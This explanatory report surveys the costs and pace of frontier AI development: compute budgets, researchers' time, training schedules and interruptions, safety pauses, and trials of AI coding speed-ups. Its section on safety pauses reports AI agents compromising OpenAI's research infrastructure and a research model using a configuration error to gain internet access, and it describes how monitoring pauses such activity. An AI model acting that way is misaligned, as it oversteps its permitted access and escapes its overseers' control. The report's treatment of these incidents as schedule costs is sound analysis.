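The figure for OpenAI's 2024 research budget is an outside estimate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US market regulator on 26 October before a planned share sale, provides much firmer figures for a frontier company. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, in which the company spent another $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

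These totals include the cost of running Claude for customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the split for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported spending $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, and free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of compute spending, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 left $1.2 billion, or about half.

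The $5.93 billion is an approximate figure for research compute. It depends on how Anthropic divides up its shared chips, which the company hasn't disclosed, and it includes the use of Claude by employees outside research. It also doesn't separate final runs from experiments. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of research compute as those of the three companies above, it spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on final runs in those six months, for all the models it trained. This is a guess, because Anthropic may well divide its compute differently.

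Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Figures in the prospectus are consistent with the rate for Anthropic, whose spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, or 4.1 times a year. OpenAI still spends more and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

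Chip-hours have probably grown more slowly than spending in recent months. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on capacity rented at short notice, which The Tribune notes costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic expects to use more short-notice capacity in the near term. Dividing the third-quarter bill by a long-term rental price would therefore overestimate the chip-hours.

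Anthropic's existing commitments alone would not sustain the fourfold growth for another year. At the end of September it was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year, and fourfold growth would require roughly $100 billion over the following twelve months. Purchase and lease commitments due in that period total $69.8 billion, nearly all for compute, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Short-term rentals could fill the gap, so the trend could still continue.

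Research compute may also be growing faster than the cost of final runs. At Anthropic, compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the cost of final runs has kept growing at its earlier rate of 2.4 times a year, final runs are a shrinking share of research compute, and a factor of ten based on 2024 data is already too low. Developers have published too little about recent runs for anyone to check this.

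### Research, customers and staff

The next table shows costs, in millions of dollars, for the three companies whose costs can be broken down this way. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, and the first row for Anthropic, come from Epoch AI. Anthropic's second row combines its compute spending for 2025 with its total costs of $12.65 billion, the sum of the $4.59 billion in revenue and $8.06 billion operating loss that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives for that year. Anthropic's third row uses the split by Tom's Hardware and the same kind of calculation.

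| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 including other | in staff | 9,700 |
| Anthropic, 2025, from the prospectus | 7,300 including customers | in research | 5,350 including other | in staff | 12,650 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least 5,930 | at most 3,020 | 8,030 including other | in staff | 16,980 |
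| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 314 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 312 |

The rows cover periods of six, nine and twelve months, so their amounts are not directly comparable. Percentages are also hard to compare because some of the costs are unrelated to developing models. Staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai cover all employees, including those in sales and administration. Anthropic's combined figure for staff and other costs in 2026 includes large fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

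The two rows for Anthropic in 2025 compare Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports of the company's own projections, with the figures Anthropic later disclosed. Epoch AI's estimate of total compute spending, $6.8 billion, was 7% below the later figure, but its estimate of all other spending, including staff, was too low by nearly half. Part of the reason may be that the reported projection was for EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes depreciation and that companies often adjust to exclude pay in shares.

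In 2024 Cottier expected labour to become a smaller part of total costs as models used more compute, according to TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*. As a rough comparison, staff account for 25% of the combined cost of staff and research compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. These shares are below Cottier and colleagues' range of 29% to 49%, but both companies rent most or all of their chips. At rental prices, the older range becomes 17% to 32%, which includes both companies' shares, so their accounts are not evidence that the staff share has fallen.

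Anthropic's recent growth fits Cottier's expectation better. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Compute spending in the third quarter was up 382%, so compute spending per employee rose by nearly 80%. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute for each employee. If two-thirds of that still goes to research, the average employee would have to cost about $2 million a year for staff to reach even 29% of the combined cost. That is possible because the company's shares have risen so much in value, but the staff share has probably fallen unless pay per employee has risen nearly as fast as compute spending per employee.

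### Whether followers pay less

Companies behind the frontier may be able to skip many of the leaders' experiments. They can learn which methods work from papers and rumours. They can also train their models on a leading model's output, a practice called distillation, or study that model's behaviour for clues about how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to focus. Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers avoid a lot of experimentation this way, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs.

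MiniMax fits that prediction. Its ratio implies $440 million of research compute for every $100 million of final runs, compared with $1.04 billion at OpenAI. It also seems to have learned directly from a leader, since Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. But Z.ai's ratio implies about $810 million for the same final runs, which is not clearly different from OpenAI's given the uncertainty in both. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's figure would be about $820 million. Denain and Wu concluded that three companies were too few to settle the matter.

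The share spent on final runs is also an imperfect test. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run. A follower copies the best ideas, spends $90 million on experiments and trains a smaller model for $10 million. The follower spends a tenth as much, but final runs make up 10% of research compute at both companies. Z.ai could have saved a great deal this way without changing the share it spent on final runs.

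OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax did over their respective years. This difference in total spending doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI was also developing more capable models and paying for research that might take years to produce results. Part of a follower's advantage comes from working later, when chips are cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and the leader benefits from those improvements too.

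OPT-175B is a more direct example, because Meta set out to replicate a model whose design OpenAI had described in a paper. The project still cost about twice as much as its largest run. A developer working from a published design still has to get the software working on its own chips and recover from failed runs. This suggests that copying a known model costs considerably more than the final run alone, although one project from 2022 isn't enough to determine how much Meta saved compared with OpenAI.

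A proper test would compare everything a leader and a follower spent to reach the same capability, and would adjust for the follower having done the work later. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, so it can't be used as the follower's total spending. Based on the evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai, the reduction in research compute for followers could be anywhere from zero to a little over half, for the same amount of final training.

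## Finding where the working hours and the months go

When an AI assistant saves staff hours, the model is released sooner only if that work was holding up the release. Estimating what AI could save therefore requires knowing how research staff spend their time and what is holding up the project at each point in the year.

### How researchers describe their work

In *Automation of AI R&D*, an early account of this work, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four of them had helped develop either large language models at frontier companies or leading open models. Owen asked them to describe a typical day, their main tasks, and which tasks AI might take over in the next five years. He also asked how much time they would save if AI could do two sample tasks, testing a change to a model's design and fixing an error in code that runs on GPUs.

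Six of the eight stressed that planning matters because a poor choice of topic can spoil a whole project. Planning seems to take little time, judging by their descriptions, but Owen could not put a figure on it because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight said that writing and debugging code was important and took a lot of time. For most of them it was a core part of the job, though the more senior people did less of it because they were managing others.

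Debugging takes so long partly because a researcher who gets a strange result has to guess the cause, design a test and run it before returning to the original question. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method, and guessed that debugging took 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work.

The participants disagreed about how many hours AI could save. One had spent at least a month programming variants of a single technique, and thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would do 60% of their work. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight expected a substantial effect if AI could do at least one of the sample tasks. The sceptics said that the slow part of their work is open-ended, such as finding out why code that runs without an error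 message gives the wrong answer. One also argued that researchers learn which choices an experiment involves by writing the code themselves. If so, researchers who left the coding to AI would later need some of the saved hours to understand the results.

Each of these figures is one person's guess about one kind of job, and the figures depend heavily on the job. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them, while two who worked at large scale described it as a significant task. One of those two kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. Researchers at frontier companies work at the largest scale, so they probably spend more time running experiments than most of the people Owen interviewed.

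The interviews are also from 2024, when AI did much less of the coding. Six of the eight interviewees expected AI mostly to assist them over the next five years, without fully automating any significant task. Two years later, OpenAI says its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Engineering may still take up most of the day, but more of that time is now probably spent checking code that a model wrote.

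### Six phases of research work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of tasks. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions are too broad to distinguish the parts of an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI's version has more than sixty tasks in six phases. The table applies them to a hypothetical project on sparse attention, a way to save computation by having the model compare each token with only some of the others. The middle column follows the summary in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

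| Phase | What it covers | Example from a sparse attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choose whether this idea or a rival one gets 500 chips next month |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specify which tokens the model will compare, and what result would count as a success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the attention code and fix an error that appears only when several chips work together |
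| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Launch the training jobs and restart one after a machine fails |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Find out whether a low score on long documents comes from the idea or from a bug |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Report the result to the team that is choosing the next model's design |

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training, such as pre-training and post-training, but decided against it partly because tasks like writing experiment code would appear in every stage. Phases group similar work together, which makes them useful for counting staff hours. Stages are more useful for estimating calendar time, because one stage often has to finish before the next can start.

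The list doesn't show how long each task takes. If AI took over 30 of 60 tasks, but those 30 filled only a tenth of the working week, 90% of the hours would remain. Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5, but an average of those ratings wouldn't show the share of hours automated either.

Measured hours for each phase would solve this problem, but nobody seems to have published them for researchers at a frontier company. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how they divided their working time, but it did not publish the shares (METR, 2026). The answers might not have been reliable anyway, because the most common flaw in the data was an impossible total. METR flagged a total as impossible when even the lowest reading of a person's answers added up to 150% of their time or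 more.

OpenAI has used the six phases to classify the text that its coding agents produce. This shows what researchers delegate but not how long they spend on each phase, since a person may ask for a long program in a minute and then spend an afternoon deciding whether to trust it. Owen suggested measuring the time directly, for example by recording researchers' screens. Until someone does this at a frontier company, an estimator should try several values for the share of hours that goes to coding and debugging, such as 40%, 60% and 80%, and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

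### How long final runs last

Machine time is better documented, at least for models whose developers publish details. The median final training run in Cottier and colleagues' data on leading models up to 2023 lasted about 33 days. Meta's OPT-175B also trained for about 33 days, on 992 chips. BLOOM, which is almost the same size, took about three and a half months on 384 chips. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 57 days on its 2,048 chips, if all of them ran throughout.

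These durations have not grown in proportion to computation. Grok 4 used about 150 times as many FLOP as V3, but 200,000 chips sharing its estimated 246 million chip-hours equally would have finished in about 51 days. Developers have handled most of the growth by using more and faster chips. A much longer run would commit the team to a design while chips and training methods kept improving, and a rival that started later could overtake them.

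Adding chips shortens some stages more than others. Pre-training divides fairly well among many chips, since each can work on a different part of the text. Reinforcement learning divides less well, because extra chips don't shorten the wait for the longest attempt in each batch. As developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, buying more chips may therefore do less to shorten the overall training time.

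### What interrupts a run

A large training job depends on thousands of chips working in step, so one failure can stop all of them. Meta reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over about two months of training OPT-175B, and that it had to take more than 100 servers out of service. As a result, a run that needed 33 days of machine time took about twice that long.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives a more detailed count of interruptions for the largest model, which trained on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Only 47 of those stops were planned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Unplanned stops came about every three hours, but the job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average stop must have taken up less than about 17 minutes. Meta had automated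 most of the recovery, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Larger clusters have less time to recover between failures. At the failure rate per chip that Meta reported, a job on 100,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about every half hour. If each stop still took 17 minutes, the run would lose at least a third of its time. Developers that train on so many chips need hardware that fails less often, faster recovery, or software that keeps the other chips running when one fails.

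Few public failure counts exist for the newest frontier models, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that restarts still slow training. The model trained slowly after each restart, which lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. A drop of that size would extend a run planned for twelve weeks to fourteen.

Failures also take up staff time, because someone has to find the faulty machine and decide whether a rising training error will pass or requires going back to an earlier copy of the model. Once a run has begun, AI could shorten it by doing this work faster, but not by writing experiment code faster.

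### Drawing the critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Its length is the shortest time the project can take. To find the critical path, a planner lists every step, how long it takes and which steps must finish before it can start. This gives the earliest time each step can start. The planner then works backwards from the release to find each step's slack, which is how far it can slip without delaying the release. Steps with no slack are on the critical path.

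The table shows an invented schedule of 52 weeks for one model.

| Step | Weeks | What it waits for | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1–14 | Nothing | None |
| Preparing pre-training data | 1–11 | Nothing, runs in parallel | 4 weeks |
| Building tasks and grading programs for reinforcement learning | 1–20 | Nothing, runs in parallel | 10 weeks |
| Choosing the design | 15 | An evaluation: results of the small experiments | None |
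| Pre-training | 16–27 | A decision on the design, and the data | None |
| Preparing software to serve customers | 16–25 | A decision on the design, then runs in parallel | 26 weeks |
| Mid-training | 28–30 | A run: pre-training | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 31–38 | A run: mid-training, and the tasks | None |
| Final fine-tuning | 39–41 | A run: reinforcement learning | None |
| Capability and safety tests | 42–46 | A run: final fine-tuning | None |
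| Fixing weaknesses and retesting | 47–50 | An evaluation: the tests | None |
| Deciding whether to release | 51 | An evaluation: the retest | None |
| Release | 52 | A decision, and the serving software | None |

Pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning take 23 of the 52 weeks on the critical path. The tests, the fixes and the two decisions take another 11. The remaining 18 weeks go to small experiments, final fine-tuning and the release.

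Building the reinforcement learning tasks takes 20 weeks, longer than any other step in the schedule, and may well take the most staff time too. But halving those 20 weeks would not make the release any earlier, because the tasks are already finished before the model completes mid-training and can't be used until then.

Halving the 14 weeks of small experiments would let the team choose a design in week 8 instead of week 15, but pre-training would begin only four weeks earlier because the data would not be ready until the end of week 11. To gain the other three weeks, the team would also have to speed up data preparation. Someone estimating the effect of AI therefore has to recalculate the critical path after each change, since a step that had slack before may now be delaying the project.

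A list of tasks can leave out dependencies that come from sharing chips. If small experiments for the next model need the cluster that is pre-training the current one, they have to wait even though they don't need the results of that pre-training. A planner can treat this as another dependency, or assign some of the chips to experiments and allow more time for pre-training.

Real projects are also less orderly. A bad test result may send the model back to reinforcement learning, and a surprising experimental result may reopen the choice of design. A more realistic schedule would give each step a range of durations and some chance of being repeated. Steps with little slack, such as preparing the data in this example, will sometimes be on the critical path.

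The time between releases is not a reliable measure of how long a model takes to develop. A company that starts a model every four months and spends a year on each will release one every four months, with three in development at any time. If it later releases one every two months, it may have shortened its projects or just started them more often.

### Safety work and pauses

A training schedule should include safety tests and pauses. How much a pause delays a release depends on what it stops and when. In the invented schedule, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning in week 33 would delay the release by two weeks. In week 20, the model would still be in pre-training, so the same halt would not delay the release unless it also stopped the team from testing the tasks they were building.

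For example, on 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its security. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities.

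OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August, after the two-week pause, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and engineers had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to the more secure systems. The restrictions therefore affected the schedule for longer than the official pause. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how many days Astra lost.

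The company did publish figures on how chip allocation changed. In the week after the August restrictions, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the data, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

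OpenAI interprets this as a sign that researchers moved some training and experiments to other models, and reports from its staff support that. So a restriction on one model can delay that model while leaving most of the chips busy. The company loses less money than the length of the delay suggests, since it gets other research in return, though that research may be worth less than what it had planned. The data cover one week and only some reinforcement learning workloads, and OpenAI's Astra work had already been disrupted since July. They don't show what would happen if a pause covered every model and researchers had nowhere else to move the work.

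A second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

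That pause lasted 11 days and also covered the internal use of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If researchers rely on their company's newest models to write code and monitor experiments, they would lose some of that help during such a pause, which could slow even the projects it didn't cover. They could reduce the loss by using older models.

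The two pauses add up to 25 days in the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. They covered different work, and the restrictions continued between them, so the total doesn't measure OpenAI's delay. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra dated 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed. OpenAI therefore produced another model in the series soon afterwards, but it may have done much of the training before the pause, and the test date doesn't show when the model would otherwise have been ready.

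Monitoring can add a smaller delay that continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning with tools on its more capable models, and estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If writing attempts takes up 70% of each reinforcement learning step, as in the *RollPacker* experiment, and the monitoring has to share the same chips, each step would take about 14% longer. The eight weeks of reinforcement learning in the invented schedule would become a little over nine. With enough extra chips, the stage could still take eight weeks, but it would cost the company more.

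Monitoring can also pause a run. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A frontier model's schedule therefore needs to allow time for these pauses as well as for broken hardware. OpenAI has not published how often the pauses happen.

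## Testing how much AI speeds up research tasks

A project plan can show which steps delay a release, but not how much faster AI would make them. Asking researchers for an estimate is easy, but people can be wrong about whether AI saves them any time. A better test compares similar work done with and without AI. Most of these tests have studied software developers outside the frontier companies, so anyone estimating the speed-up at OpenAI or Anthropic has to judge how well the results apply there.

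### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up tasks with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks a person may do with AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time probably comes from AI. Timing the same task with and without AI would be ideal, but a person who repeats a task has already learned from the first attempt.

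Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is less reliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the early adopters of AI were submitting far more code changes than their colleagues even before they adopted it. In a simple comparison, that existing difference would have looked like an effect of AI.

Even in a randomised trial, the measured speed-up depends on who takes part and what they do. A developer who knows a program well has less to gain from AI than a newcomer who needs help finding the right file. The choice of task can also favour AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. All participants had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) as quickly as possible.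 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite a speed-up of 56% from that trial. They also point out that most software work is unlike writing a basic server, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

A study also has to define when a task is finished. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code and 10 to tidy it up, while an AI agent writes it in 10 minutes but leaves 40 minutes of tidying. The speed-up is 6 if timing stops when the code first runs, but 1.4 if it stops when the code is ready for colleagues to use. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025), a talk about the METR trial described below, lists some of the work that comes after the first draft, such as checking that the change hasn't broken something else and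 making the change follow the project's conventions.

Finally, researchers have to decide whose time to count. If AI saves the programmer 20 minutes but a reviewer spends an extra 15, the team has saved only 5. Waiting time is also hard to count, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs.

Published results also use different scales. Some report the change in how long a task takes, and others report the speed-up, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it. A 50% cut in time is a speed-up of 2, a 20% cut is 1.25, and a 19% increase is 0.84.

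### METR's trial in early 2025

METR, which did the survey of technical workers mentioned earlier, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

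Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. Because they listed the tasks before the coin toss, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

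Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the team corrected for that using the developers' predictions. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

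Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write instructions, wait for the AI and check its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Many said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. Tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they were predicted to take, so a study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a gain.

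The slowdown is out of date because developers now use much better models and agents. The finding that experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points is still relevant. Becker suggested that the code frontier companies use to serve their models may resemble the trial's mature open-source projects more than disposable experiment scripts do. The trial is therefore better evidence about maintaining a company's main codebase than about trying out research ideas.

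### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them newer and smaller. The table gives METR's (2026) results for both trials, with the changes in time converted to speed-ups.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up (interval) |
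|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include no effect. More importantly, the trial probably missed the work that AI speeds up most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

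A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All nine would take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, a twofold speed-up. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no speed-up.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people who disliked working without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much.

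An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The estimate rises to about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. Those assumptions are guesses, so the true speed-up could be higher than 20%.

METR is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using set tasks, and assigning AI to people rather than to tasks. A developer who has to do everything either with AI or without it has less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people may refuse to join. The problem would probably be worse at a frontier company, where staff rely on AI heavily and a month without it would be expensive. For such a company, the second trial gives at best a low estimate of the speed-up in coding.

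### Why reported savings run high

Surveys don't require people to work without AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

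AI can speed up people's work more than it raises the value of that work, because people take on different tasks when AI makes them faster to do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the gain in the value of their work, and the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

For example, a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis that AI can't speed up. With AI, the researcher does 36 hours of analysis and spends the other 4 building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The new week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, so its speed-up is 1.9. The old week's work would still take 40 hours with AI, so its speed-up is 1. If the dashboard is worth as much as 6 hours of analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by only 5%. All three figures are correct, but 1.9 would greatly overstate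 how much faster the research is going.

Records of AI use have the same weakness. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because the transcripts leave out work done without the tool. For one employee whose work METR checked, tasks they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the time the model estimated.

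The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once. Trials in which people work on one task at a time could miss such gains, although the extra tasks may be less important.

METR (2026) considered an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. Under a standard economic assumption, that saving would raise total output by only about 17%. METR thought even 17% was probably too high, because the tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of their work.

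These errors can also distort estimates of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses engineers' reported gains in a rough calculation of this. If the engineers overestimated their gains, the calculation overstates the feedback from AI progress to further progress.

### A company that doubled its output of code changes

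He and colleagues followed a company for much longer than any of the trials lasted. The company sells customer-support software and did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

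The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

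Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came over months of further use. The later increase could mean that people gradually learn to use AI well, but productive developers may also use it more. Two other methods, which compared each new user only with developers who had not yet started, gave average increases of 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI very likely raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

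The researchers checked whether engineers might be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number of pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase doesn't seem to result from how the work was counted, although none of these checks measures how useful the added code was.

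Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI programs took over much of the checking. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but this measure would not detect code that works now and will be hard to maintain later.

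This company is probably more like a frontier laboratory than most, since its engineers had generous access to AI and were strongly encouraged to use it. The pressure on its reviewers also matches the review bottleneck that The Decoder reported at Anthropic. Output rose by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A laboratory might therefore gain more on new experiment code than on old infrastructure.

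The study can't show whether a laboratory would learn more from its experiments, because working on customer-support software doesn't involve waiting for training runs or interpreting ambiguous results. It also can't show how much newer models helped, because when the researchers tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### From code written to products released

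A pull request is only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who started using AI tools with similar developers and compared how their work changed. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

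The gains were smaller for finished work. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. At those rates, a developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases a year would make 280 commits and 13 releases, or about 22 commits per release instead of 10. LeadDev reports an even wider gap for the independent agents, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

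Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and making the parts work together. Alternatively, some of the new code may not be worth releasing, each release may contain more improvements than before, or developers may not yet have finished projects they started with the newest tools. The study also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces but no rise in total use. That is some evidence against a large hidden improvement in quality, but people have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps got better.

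Commits can nearly triple while releases rise by less than a third, but that ratio may not hold at a frontier laboratory. A laboratory can learn from an experiment script that it never releases, so more of its code may be useful. But it releases few models, and each has to wait for chips and safety tests that most software doesn't need.

### Tests on research itself

Much less evidence exists on whether AI can do research rather than write code for it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

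For a laboratory, this suggests that agents could save a lot of engineering time while people still have to choose the right experiment and judge what it proves. It does not measure a speed-up, because a rejected result has no completion time to compare with a human's. Two cases are also too few to estimate reliably how often agents fail, since agents that succeed half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. And the agents worked alone, whereas a researcher at a laboratory could correct them along the way.

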